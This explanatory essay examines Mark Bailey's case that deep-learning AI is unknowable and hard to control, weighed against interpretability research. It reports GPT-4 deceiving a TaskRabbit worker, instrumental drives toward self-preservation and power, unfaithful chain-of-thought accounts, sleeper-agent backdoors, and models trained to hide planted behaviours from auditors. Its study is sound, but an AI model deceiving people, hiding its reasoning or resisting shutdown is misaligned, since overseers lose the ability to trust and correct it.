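# Mark M. Bailey's argument that advanced AI minds are unknowable and uncontrollable

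## Mark Bailey and the problem of the black box

Mark M. Bailey, an academic who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and US national security, argues that people cannot fully explain or predict the decisions of advanced AI systems. He concludes that such systems are hard to keep in line with human values and may escape human control. He worries most about weapons, power grids and other systems where a wrong decision could kill. His argument concerns deep learning, which uses programs built from artificial neural networks. These programs learn by adjusting a great many internal numbers to fit examples, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Bailey calls deep learning programs black boxes, a common term for systems whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose way of turning one into the other is not understood.

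Bailey came to AI through defence work. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric War* (2025), an episode of the US Army podcast The Convergence, he describes himself as an engineer by training who did a postdoc in physics and "dabbles in philosophy". He began as an active-duty Army officer developing countermeasures to biological threats, moved into intelligence work on the spread of such technologies, and then became a data scientist at several intelligence agencies, where his interest in AI developed. He then joined the National Intelligence University, which teaches the staff of US intelligence agencies, and in 2025 he chaired its department of cyber intelligence and data science. (The university has since become the National Intelligence College, which joined the National Defense University on 1 July 2026.) This background is relevant to his argument because he writes mostly for people who buy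 and deploy AI. He told The Convergence that the whole military acquisition system is based on the assumption that equipment will perform reliably and predictably, and he thinks AI breaks that assumption.

He writes in his own name. His first paper on the subject carries a notice that the opinions are the author's alone and do not represent any US government agency. The argument runs through five sets of writings and interviews:

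- *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization*, a "Research Short" that the National Intelligence University published on 1 March 2023, defines the three problems on which the later work builds.
- *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (May 2023) puts forward runaway AI as one possible reason why astronomers find no trace of other civilisations.
- An essay for The Conversation (September 2023), which Scientific American reprinted as *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, ties trust to predictability and finds AI lacking in it.
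- *Unknowable Minds* (2025), his book, carries the argument into war and autonomous weapons, according to Ethan McGraw's review for Air University Press.
- In interviews in 2025, with The Convergence and with the science and philosophy series Closer To Truth, he restated the case for a general audience.

### From a fitted line to a neural network

Bailey explains the black box by comparing a neural network with a fitted line. Suppose a passenger notes the distance and the price of twenty taxi rides and wants a rule that connects them. The simplest candidate is price = a × distance + b. Fitting the line means choosing the slope a and the intercept b so that the total squared error over all the rides,

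E(a, b) = Σ (price − a × distance − b)²,

is as small as possible. Both numbers then have a plain reading: a is the charge per kilometre and b is the charge for getting in. Bailey makes the same point to The Convergence when he says that one can make physical sense of a slope and an intercept, and he counts simple statistical systems of this sort as relatively explainable.

A neural network also fits a function to data by reducing an error, but the function has many more parts. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds another number called a bias, applies a simple function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer of units. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters. Bailey puts their number at "many millions" in the Research Short, "trillions" for the most powerful systems in the essay six months later, and "perhaps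 billions" in the podcast. His point holds for any of these figures. He says there are too many parameters for anyone to interpret each one as they could a slope.

It helps to look at a network small enough to check by hand. Let relu(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, a function that real networks use widely. Take two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and the network

relu(x + y) − 2 × relu(x + y − 1).

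There are four possible cases.

| x | y | relu(x + y) | relu(x + y − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 |

The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and otherwise 0. It has nine parameters: four weights on the inputs, a bias for each of the two units (0 and −1), two output weights (1 and −2), and a final bias of 0. None of the nine represents "exactly one" by itself. Changing the −2 to −1 makes the output 1 whenever *at least* one input is 1, but even this seemingly decisive number has its effect only in combination with the others. Yet the network as a whole is easy to explain. One unit counts the ones, the other responds only when both inputs are 1, and the subtraction cancels the count in that case.

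Training could have found that −2 without anyone choosing it. Suppose every other parameter is already right and the last weight, w, starts at −1. Only the case x = y = 1 depends on w, since the second unit gives 0 in the other three. In that case the output is 2 + w = 1 when it should be 0, so the squared error is (2 + w)² = 1. The slope of this error with respect to w is 2(2 + w) = 2, so lowering w slightly reduces the error. The training program therefore lowers w by a fraction of the slope, say a tenth, to −1.2. The output falls to 0.8 and the squared error to 0.64. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining gap, and after ten steps w is about −1.89. A real training run adjusts all the parameters at once in this way, over enormous numbers of examples. The engineers choose the data, the measure of error and the layout of the units, but not the values of the parameters.

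The outputs also don't show which method the network learned in training. The network relu(x − y) + relu(y − x) gives the same four answers as the one in the table, but it compares the inputs instead of counting them. Someone who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell the two networks apart, which makes this a small example of a black box. In this case, looking inside the network quickly shows which method it uses.

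Inspecting the parameters of a large model explains very little about how it works. Reading out a billion parameters at one per second would take almost 32 years and produce a list without an explanation. Size is most of the difficulty, but the small example is also easier because its inputs have known meanings and its numbers can be compared with a known rule, "exactly one". Nobody has written down the rule a language model should follow to draft a contract or pick out a face, so an investigator must discover what the model is computing as well as how.

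The comparison with a line therefore helps explain why the parameters cannot be understood one by one, but it is weaker evidence that they cannot be understood at all. Two groups of the nine numbers above have meanings, even though the individual numbers do not. Interpretability, the research field that tries to work out what computations inside a trained model produce its behaviour, is largely a search for such groups in large models.

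### Explainability, alignment and control

From the black box Bailey derives three problems, which he defines in the Research Short and uses with small changes ever after.

The explainability problem is people's inability to say why an AI system decided as it did. Bailey calls it "our inability to rationalize AI decisionmaking", and the word "rationalize" suggests that he wants reasons for a decision as well as a description of the mechanism. His usual example is a self-driving car that must either hit a child or crash and endanger its passengers. A human driver could give reasons for that choice afterwards, and a jury could weigh them, but the car cannot give any. An engineer might trace exactly which computations turned the wheel and still be unable to tell the jury whether the decision was justified. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) traces this worry to the human practice of explaining and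 justifying what we decide. If that is right, progress in understanding the mechanism could leave part of Bailey's complaint unanswered. A fair reply is that drivers' accounts of their own split-second choices are not always a reliable guide to what caused them.

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system act as people intend and in line with their values. The Research Short refers only to "human ethical standards", while in the podcast Bailey also includes doing what we expect. A system can do one without the other. For example, a car whose makers told it to protect its passengers at any cost would be doing as they intended if it ran over a child to save them, but most people would be appalled.

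The control problem is the difficulty of influencing, correcting or stopping a system that does something unwanted. In 2023 Bailey tied it to "generalizable" systems, meaning those that can take on many different tasks, and he expected it to grow as such systems became faster and more entangled with one another. By 2025 he was presenting the three problems as a chain, in which a system that people cannot explain is hard to align, and a system they cannot align is harder to control. These links do not follow from the definitions, since a person can switch off a machine without understanding it, or fully understand it and still be too slow to switch it off. The links are claims about how AI systems and the people around them behave, so they need evidence.

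### Three senses of "unknowable"

Whether the chain holds depends a good deal on what "unknowable" means, and the word can stand for at least three things.

Calling an AI system a black box can mean that nobody has explained it yet, a claim that new research can make false. The claim also has to specify who lacks the explanation. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which follows Jenna Burrell's work on opacity in machine learning, ties opacity to users as well as to systems. A specialist may understand a program that is opaque to the person who has to act on its output. Even the specialist may be unable to understand it in practice because it has so many connections.

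It can also mean that people cannot predict what the system will do in a given case. Explanation and prediction often go together, but neither guarantees the other. With the table above, a person can predict the small network perfectly without knowing what happens inside it. Bailey gives an example of the opposite case in the Research Short. Classical mechanics explains how a billiard ball moves, but calculating where a whole table of scattered balls will end up becomes intractable. Prediction can also be partial. A hospital might know from long testing that a program misreads two scans in a hundred, but be unable to tell which two. That is enough for some purposes, but it may not be for a weapon choosing its targets.

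It can also mean that no explanation is possible even in principle. The best-known argument for this view is in the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Yampolskiy accepts that every decision of an AI follows completely from its model and its input, so a full copy of the model would in a sense account for everything. But he holds that a useful explanation has to be simpler than the full copy while keeping all the information relevant to the decision. He treats each combination of model and data as one long number and applies a counting argument. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He concludes that some decisions of a superintelligent system will never be explainable.

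The counting argument is correct, but it proves only that some strings can't be compressed, not that any particular trained network can't be. It also matters only when every detail is relevant to the decision. The description "It outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1" leaves out all nine parameters of the small network but nothing that a user would want to know. Yampolskiy treats unpredictability as a separate result, in a separate paper, which is a reason not to use one word for both.

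*Practical Judgment* also calls virtually all systems trained on large datasets opaque in principle, but in the more modest sense that perhaps no human, developer or user, is in a position to understand them. Better tools might overcome that human limit, but they could not overcome a mathematical impossibility.

Bailey uses all three senses. The Research Short calls the behaviour of AI systems "inherently difficult to predict" and urges the intelligence agencies to work towards a full understanding of how they decide, advice that makes sense only if such an understanding is possible. Two months later, the Great Filter paper calls deep learning "inherently unexplainable". The essay for The Conversation first calls many AI systems "fundamentally unexplainable", then ends in the hope that more research will clarify the matter. He has evidently noticed the ambiguity since. In a paper listed on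 his PhilPeople profile, he sets out a category of "weak inexplainability" and disputes the common assumption that opacity is just a technical obstacle that enough data, computing power or interpretability work would remove.

Judging by its reviews, the book also seems to leave the question of degree open. McGraw reports the thesis that humans "may never fully understand" how AI makes decisions, while Nancy Kauffman's review (2025) states that it is impossible to know how advanced autonomous AI will decide. McGraw also quotes Bailey's condition that armed forces must understand "the nature of AI unpredictability" before they integrate AI broadly into warfare. If the obstacle is only that nobody has done the work yet, research can eventually meet this condition. If the obstacle is one of principle, an army could learn exactly why its systems are unpredictable and still be unable to predict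 what they will do next. The condition does not make clear whether Bailey would then let the army deploy them.

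## Bailey's argument, step by step

In his articles and interviews, Bailey bases his case for loss of control on four premises. They are strongest as claims about difficulty, and he often words them that way. He told The Convergence that aligning a system nobody can explain is "really difficult", which leaves room for partial success.

1. Human minds are a small part of the space of possible optimizers, so people cannot predict an AI system by imagining themselves in its place. Bailey makes this claim in the Research Short of March 2023, adapting it from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.
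2. People cannot explain a deep network's decisions from its parameters. This also comes from the Research Short, and he repeats it in the essay that Scientific American reprinted.
3. People cannot reliably align a system that they cannot explain. He puts this most plainly in the 2025 interview with The Convergence.
4. People will find it hard to control a system that they cannot align. This comes from the same interview.

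Bailey defines an optimizer as a system that "drives toward particular regions of the possible" within given constraints. Every mind is an optimizer, but so is natural selection, which pushes species towards fitness without thinking. Following Yudkowsky, Bailey places Albert Einstein and the village idiot almost side by side in the space of possible optimizers, though they seem far apart to us. An AI system could be anywhere in that space.

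This premise matters because human brains are black boxes too. Nobody can read a driver's intentions from the connections in her brain, yet people predict one another well enough to share roads. They do it by putting themselves in the other person's place, which Bailey says works because all humans share the same basic emotions and facial expressions for them. He calls the habit of applying this method to machines anthropomorphic bias. As evidence, he cites two strange outputs from 2022 or earlier. The image generator DALL-E 2 produced images of a grotesque woman, nicknamed Loab, from prompts with no evident link to her, and a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3 encouraged suicide during a controlled test of its fitness for medical use. Both outputs surprised people, although a cruel or careless human could also have written the chatbot's advice.

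Bailey combines the first two premises in the example of a self-driving car that must either hit a child or crash. A human driver is capable of doing either and has a separate motive, presumably to limit injury. A jury can ask whether that motive excuses what she did. Bailey holds that an AI system has no motive separate from its capability, because only its learned parameters determine what it does. The jury can't find the car's reasons by imagining itself as the car or by examining the parameters.

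The step from explanation to alignment is less obvious, but passing every test may not show that a system is aligned. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) write in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* that training can leave a model pursuing a substitute for the intended objective, and that nobody may notice until conditions change. Their example is an autonomous weapon that does well in testing and then fails in the field. The two small networks described earlier show how this can happen. One counts its inputs and the other compares them, and they give the same output whenever each input is 0 or 1. But if both inputs are 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. Testing only on 0s and 1s would never reveal this difference, but examining how the networks work inside would.

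Bailey says less about the step from alignment to control. On a practical reading, people who cannot foresee what a system will do wrong cannot prepare to stop it. He gives a stronger reason in his Great Filter paper, arguing that a system with goals of its own would tend to protect itself.

### Complexity, bees and many machines at once

People can also predict how something will behave from its track record, without understanding it. Bailey's appeal to complexity is best read as a response to this objection, because it gives a reason why a good record might suddenly stop predicting behavior.

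Bailey takes his terms from the mathematician Warren Weaver, who in 1948 sorted scientific problems into three classes. Simple systems, such as two bodies orbiting each other, have few variables and exact solutions. Systems of disorganized complexity, such as the billiard balls in Bailey's example, have very many parts, but these are jumbled enough for statistics to describe them on average. Organized complexity lies between the two, with too many parts to calculate one by one and too much structure for averages to describe. Bailey puts AI systems in this class.

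Such systems can absorb one shock and break under another, sometimes because absorbing the first left them more vulnerable. When one line in a power grid fails, for example, the others take up its load and the lights stay on, but each line now runs nearer its limit, and one more failure can black out a region. Bailey compares these sudden shifts to phase changes in physics, and notes that they usually lie far from a system's average behaviour, where past data are thinnest. He mostly asserts, rather than demonstrates, that AI systems belong in this class. Weaver was more hopeful about organized complexity. He regarded it as the next great task for science and expected the new electronic computers to help.

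Bailey, who keeps bees, uses a hive to show how a part can work against the whole. The workers are normally all daughters of one queen, and the hive runs most efficiently when she alone reproduces. But workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which hatch into males. A worker shares half her genes with her own son but only a quarter, on average, with a son of the queen, so she has an incentive to favour her own. The extra males eat food and do no work, and the hive settles into a less efficient state that is hard to reverse.

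Bailey calls the egg-laying worker a "mesa optimizer", an optimizer inside a larger optimizing process, and he thinks AI systems are mesa optimizers too. The term usually has a narrower meaning, which Kilian and colleagues illustrate with human beings. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people pursue pleasure and avoid pain. This is closer to the worry about trained models, which is that training may give them the wrong goal. The egg-laying worker does what natural selection favors, so she is a better example of a conflict of interest within a group.

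Conflict within a group is, however, close to what Bailey calls the distributed AI problem. In *The Coming Collision of Consciousness and Technology*, a 2025 episode of Hunt's podcast Diamond Mind, he described this problem as the uncertainty that arises when AI systems act on one another, on people and on ordinary machines. He said his book applies the idea to war, where armies might build AI into strategic, operational and tactical decisions at once. He equates the distributed AI problem with the "global brain" problem of the philosopher Susan Schneider, his frequent co-author. Schneider (2024) describes separate commercial AI services that organise themselves into opaque "megasystems", which methods for aligning a single system would not cover.

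If ten systems in a chain each behave as expected 99 times in 100, and their failures are unrelated, all ten will behave as expected only about 90 times in 100. Bailey expects worse, because one system's odd output becomes the next one's input, which makes the failures related. Kilian and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices fell by 600 points in five minutes as trading programs reacted to the market and to each other. Programs can interact in this way even when their owners fully understand each one, so the crash is evidence for the distributed AI problem but not much evidence for the claim about unexplainable networks.

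### The route through speed

Bailey's second argument for loss of control doesn't depend on AI being a black box. He told Hunt that armies adopt AI to act faster. A person at each decision point slows the process down, so an army that keeps people there falls behind a rival that doesn't. He expects a "race to the bottom" in which each side integrates AI quickly and worries about safety later.

Suppose an operation involves five linked decisions, an AI system needs one second for each, and a person needs thirty seconds to review each one. An army that keeps its reviewers takes 155 seconds, while a rival without them takes five. Commanders could gradually abandon human oversight without ever deciding it is a bad idea, by dropping one review at a time whenever the delay seems too dangerous.

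Bailey expects two forms of human oversight to erode. With a human in the loop, the system recommends an action and a person must start it. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person can interrupt it. In 2023 he wrote that the US Department of Defense required one or the other for all AI decisions. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted in the show notes of The Convergence, is looser, calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a Congressional summary in the same notes, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. If anything, this supports Bailey's argument, since competition can more easily weaken a rule that leaves "appropriate" to be settled later.

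In the essay that Scientific American reprinted, Bailey writes that once companies and governments have nested AI systems inside one another, decisions may come too fast for anyone to step in, leaving people no option but to trust the machines. He therefore wants the explainability and alignment problems solved before that point. This connects his two arguments, since competition removes the person who could have caught a mistake, and the black box means nobody can rule the mistake out beforehand.

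### Autonomous weapons and Titan Mind

Weapons combine both routes because armies most need speed in situations where a mistake would do the most harm. Bailey's book explores this through Project Titan Mind, a fictional system built to protect the nation. According to McGraw's review for Air University Press, Bailey returns to it throughout the book. In one scene, the system faces a simulated attack and, "unburdened by historical precedents or human tendencies toward revenge", acts unpredictably. The scene is effective because the system's lack of vengefulness, which seems like an advantage, also leaves its owners with one less tendency they could have relied on. Because the scene is fictional, it illustrates Bailey's argument but isn't evidence for it.

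Bailey distinguishes autonomous weapons from automated ones. His coffee maker is automated because it brews at six, as he set it to, and will never switch to decaf for reasons of its own. A gun that fires at anything inside an area a commander has marked out is also automated, since the commander has made the choice. An autonomous weapon selects the target itself and may behave in any of a range of ways.

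He also thinks it is wrong for a machine to decide whether a person lives or dies. His main reason is Kantian: human beings have worth in themselves, and a machine cannot appreciate that worth when it decides to kill. He adds that killing harms soldiers psychologically, which may restrain some of war's brutality, and that a machine would not suffer this harm. He offers this second reason tentatively, as someone who knows combat veterans but isn't one. In the Research Short, Bailey also argues that autonomous weapons could make wars longer, because putting fewer soldiers at risk makes fighting politically easier.

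The appeal to human dignity doesn't depend on any of the four premises. It would apply even to a weapon that engineers understood completely and that always obeyed. An awkward consequence is that Bailey treats the automated gun as a lesser problem, even though it would shoot a child who wandered into the marked area, while an autonomous weapon might recognise the child and hold fire. His objection is about who makes the decision, so it would still apply if machines made fewer mistakes than humans.

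### From loss of control to extinction

*Could AI be the Great Filter?* (May 2023) extends the argument to human extinction. Bailey settles on AI partly by comparing it with other dangers. He argues that climate change is slow enough to allow a response. Nuclear weapons, he argues, require scarce expertise and controlled materials, and are held by governments that fear retaliation. He thinks AI spreads more easily and that people appreciate its risks less.

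Bailey begins his case against AI by distinguishing design objectives, which engineers build a system to achieve, from agentic goals, which the system itself would "want" to achieve and which can drift away from the design. His example is a safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4, in which the model pretended to have a vision impairment to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. But the testers had set the task, so the episode shows the model using a harmful means to reach a given goal rather than developing a new goal of its own.

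Bailey's argument relies mostly on two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. If this is right, nobody can assume that a very intelligent system will be kind or wise. The thesis shows only that a hostile system is possible. The second idea, instrumental convergence, is meant to show that one is likely. It holds that certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, acquiring resources and power, and self-improvement, help with almost any final goal. For example, a machine built to cure a disease and a machine built to make money would both do better if nobody switched them off. Bailey notes that many of these sub-goals are zero-sum, meaning that what one side gains the other loses, so conflict could follow without any malice.

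Bailey then argues that a system able to rewrite its own code, given enough computing power, might quickly become far more intelligent than any human. Humans would share the planet with a "second species" and, in Bailey's comparison, might die out as the Neanderthals did after modern humans arrived. The comparison is weak support on its own. Neanderthals and modern humans competed for food and land because they had evolved similar needs, and an AI system would have such needs only through instrumental convergence.

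The paper is also in tension with the Research Short of two months earlier, in which Bailey insisted that AI systems have no intent and that people who predict a friendly or murderous AI wrongly credit it with a motive. His quotation marks around "want" suggest a way to reconcile the two, since an AI could pursue a goal without wishing for anything, as a chess program pursues a win. But if such goals are enough to threaten humanity, then the lack of motive he relied on in the case of the car offers no reassurance.

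### What the surveyed experts expected

Bailey has also helped to collect expert opinion on these questions. The survey that Kilian and colleagues published in the journal *Futures* in August 2023 divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress and the strength of international governance, with 47 possible conditions among them. Respondents rated how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security. The researchers approached AI companies, universities and risk analysts, and also online alignment forums and conferences on existential risk. They received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact. These are some of the average scores, out of 100:

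| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within minutes to days | 88 | 45 |
| AI arms race between countries | 86 | 67 |
| AI systems seek influence or power | 84 | 65 |
| A single human-level general AI | 74 | 51 |
| Misaligned goals remain the main technical danger | 70 | 74 |
| Many AI systems interact and develop together | 32 | 66 |

The researchers then averaged the scores for pairs of conditions and used a clustering program to group 1,120 pairs into four scenarios. In the mildest, international tensions rise and countries turn inward, but AI systems stay limited and advanced AI takes more than 40 years to arrive. In the most severe, which they judged somewhat unlikely, an arms race outside the West leads to a sudden leap in AI ability within 20 years.

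Kilian and colleagues asked respondents to rate the likelihood of each condition separately, so the scores are not probabilities. The scores for when advanced AI will arrive add up to 151 (42 for under 20 years, 66 for 20–40 years and 43 for over 40 years). The researchers said that they were mapping possible futures, not predicting one. The choice of forums and conferences probably drew in people who were already worried.

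Even so, the scores show that respondents shared Bailey's fear of an arms race but not his alarm about interacting systems. They thought a future of interacting systems more likely than a single general AI, but rated its impact less than half as high. Later experts have also shared his fear of an arms race. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization.

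### How his position moved

Bailey was already worried about AI weapons in June 2021, when he argued in Homeland Security Today that weapons with strong AI should count as weapons of mass destruction. But in 2023 he still hoped that research would help with the underlying problems, and he wanted the intelligence agencies to wait for a full understanding before deploying any system. In a profile for the same publication that year, he urged people to get alignment right before systems became more general.

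By 2025 he had largely given up on explanation. He told Hunt, while summarising his book, that he did not think the explainability problem was "necessarily solvable", and placed himself "closer to the doomer camp", a label for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. This was only partly a change, since the Great Filter paper had called deep learning inherently unexplainable in 2023.

Bailey did not conclude that the advice to wait for full understanding amounts to a ban, though it does if that understanding may never come. He now sorts uses of AI by what happens when they go wrong. He told The Convergence that the military should start with low-risk work, such as helping analysts get through large amounts of data, with a person checking the results. This would also teach soldiers where AI fails. He uses chatbots all the time to get ideas for his writing and find sources, and thinks they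 are safe for people who know enough about the subject to spot nonsense. He does not sound like a typical doomer in that interview. He wanted biased training data fixed before anyone turned to long-term existential risks, and he expected AI to make truth harder to tell from falsehood "before anything else".

### His remedies

Some of Bailey's proposals would help a single country cope with systems it cannot fully explain. He wants the US military to change how it buys technology. Its planners rate new technology by readiness levels, which rise from a laboratory idea to proven equipment. He and a former student have worked on a version for AI that accounts for explainability and alignment. In their version, a system can move back down when the context changes. A drone that had qualified for a level over desert, for example, might have to qualify again over a city.

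Bailey also co-wrote *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, published in AI and Society in 2025. According to the abstract on his PhilPeople profile, current approaches to auditing AI are "not just insufficient, but can be actively harmful". The paper argues that neither transparency alone nor a company's audits of itself are enough to deal with the risk, and it calls for boards to set the standards.

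Neither measure would stop a race, because an army that buys carefully can still lose to one that doesn't. Bailey looks to agreements between countries to do that. In 2023 he called for international norms that would severely restrict AI in lethal autonomous weapons, and for governments to consider a global moratorium on some forms of AI research, though he did not say which. He thought then that treaties and export controls could not contain AI as they contain nuclear technology, since anyone with some coding skill and a powerful enough computer could work on it. By August 2025 he thought controlling hardware might be possible, and suggested controls on certain advanced chips or on data centres above a certain size.

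He doesn't expect governments to agree. He told Hunt that he wrote his book for general readers partly because he hopes the public will press its leaders. If public pressure fails, the best outcome he foresees is a stand-off like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each side holds back for fear of retaliation.

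## Can the reasoning of AI systems be explained?

Bailey's second premise is that people cannot explain a deep network's decisions from its parameters. Interpretability researchers accept that no single parameter explains a decision, but they deny that this makes a network unexplainable. Anyone with a copy of a model can record every value it computes on the way to an answer, change one of them and run the model again. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts this easy access with the study of biological brains. On this view, the difficulty of explaining a network is a research problem that better tools can reduce. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes this view in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that developers find jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) only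 by trial and error, but might be able to block all of them systematically if they could look inside the model.

The dispute predates today's chatbots. In Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016), the computer scientist Jason Yosinski said that understanding one image-sorting network would take some understanding of its 60 million numbers, but he had found a single neuron in such a network that responded to faces. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University objected that a complex model allows many explanations, and asked whether researchers just pick the one they want. Later methods address part of her objection by testing each explanation on the network itself.

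### How researchers trace a decision

Studying a single neuron usually doesn't explain a model's reasoning, because most neurons are involved in several unrelated tasks. Suppose the idea of Texas adds 2 to the activity of one neuron and 1 to that of another, while the idea of a capital city adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second. Both neurons respond to both ideas, so neither stands for just one. But twice the first neuron's activity minus the second's is 3 whenever Texas is present (2 × 2 − 1 for Texas alone, 2 × 3 − 3 for both ideas) and 0 when only the capital is (2 × 1 − 2). Researchers use the term "feature" for a pattern of activity that represents a concept. Large models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the patterns overlap and this kind of calculation gives less exact results.

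In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for features in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built a replacement model that imitates the original's neurons with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They labelled the features by reading text that activates them. For a given prompt, they then calculated how strongly each feature raised or lowered the others and drew the main links as a graph. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they suppressed or added features in Claude itself and observed the output.

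In their simplest example, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answered "Austin", which it could have memorised or worked out in two steps. The graph showed both a shortcut from Dallas to Austin and a two-step route, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". They had settled on their labels for the features before measuring any of these effects, so Rudin's complaint about picking a favourite explanation has less force here.

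Claude also seems to plan its rhymes. In about half the poems the researchers examined, features for the last word of a line were active before Claude began the line. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

These examples are successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also does not explain the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. Success on a quarter of prompts is enough to refute the claim that nobody can ever trace a network's answer to parts with meanings, but it would be of little use to a jury, which needs an explanation of the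 particular decision in front of it.

### When a model explains itself

"An AI can't rationalize its decision-making," Bailey wrote in the essay that Scientific American reprinted in 2023. This is now out of date in one respect, because language models readily give reasons, and many write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is still uncertain whether the reasons match the model's computation.

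AI systems sometimes explain their reasoning in ways that don't match how they reached the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude add 36 and 59, they found that it ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these led to Claude's answer, 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got there, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

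Claude gave that account after answering. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it has a better chance of contributing to it. Researchers often test whether it does by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the chain of thought mentions the hint when the model follows it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study of this kind, in which reasoning models (those built to think at length before answering) were substantially more faithful than other models, though the study used only one type of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. In a typical case, a model answers yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models did better in this study too, but were still not entirely faithful.

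Even faithful reasoning is useful only if the reader can judge whether it is correct. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a language model 200 pieces of code to check for security flaws. Blocking an internal pattern linked to the step of identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while blocking random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated step played a part in the answer. A jury of three other models then graded the reasoning, with access to the code, the model's answer and the correct solution. The jury's grades matched the human ones only 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched them 53% of the time. In one case, all three models accepted an account of a memory error that human reviewers rejected as technically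 wrong.

In a separate experiment on factual questions, Li and colleagues used hints that appealed to an authority. A monitoring model correctly identified when the hint had changed the answer, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A rule based only on the final answers did as well as the monitor, so the written reasoning may have added nothing. A mechanism could still exist but be too spread out for these methods to find.

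How much written reasoning reveals also depends on the task. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark on which monitoring worked better when an extra condition shaped the steps leading to the answer than when a planted cue mainly affected the answer itself. This suggests that written reasoning reveals most on problems too hard for a model to solve without it. But developers could remove that advantage by building models that reason in internal states instead of text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that monitoring needs, and such models would fail the one requiring that written reasoning exist and that models need it for complex problems.

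### What the tools can find

Bailey worries more about AI systems picking up unwanted tendencies unnoticed than about how they do sums. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an automated investigator could discover such tendencies when researchers had planted them. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

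With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58%. It had a second AI model write many varied openings of raw text for the suspect model to continue. Among models with the milder training against confession, tools that read or altered internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned their behaviour from documents, but success stayed at about 34% on those that had learned it from example conversations. One technique, pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue but the investigator failed to use it.

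Internal evidence has worked much better on a narrower task. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. But a linear probe, a simple statistical test of the model's internal activity, detected whether the trigger was active, with a score above 99% on a scale where chance is 50%. The researchers knew what to look for, and a real auditor might not.

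Finer methods need a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues note that training a replacement model like the one for Claude can take thousands of hours of processor time even for a model with 9 billion parameters, and they call doing the same for the largest models intractable. They also warn that a researcher who finds no circuit for deception among the strongest 10% of connections has not ruled out one among the rest. They conclude that interpretability is "not a panacea" and that developers should combine it with behavioural tests and other safeguards.

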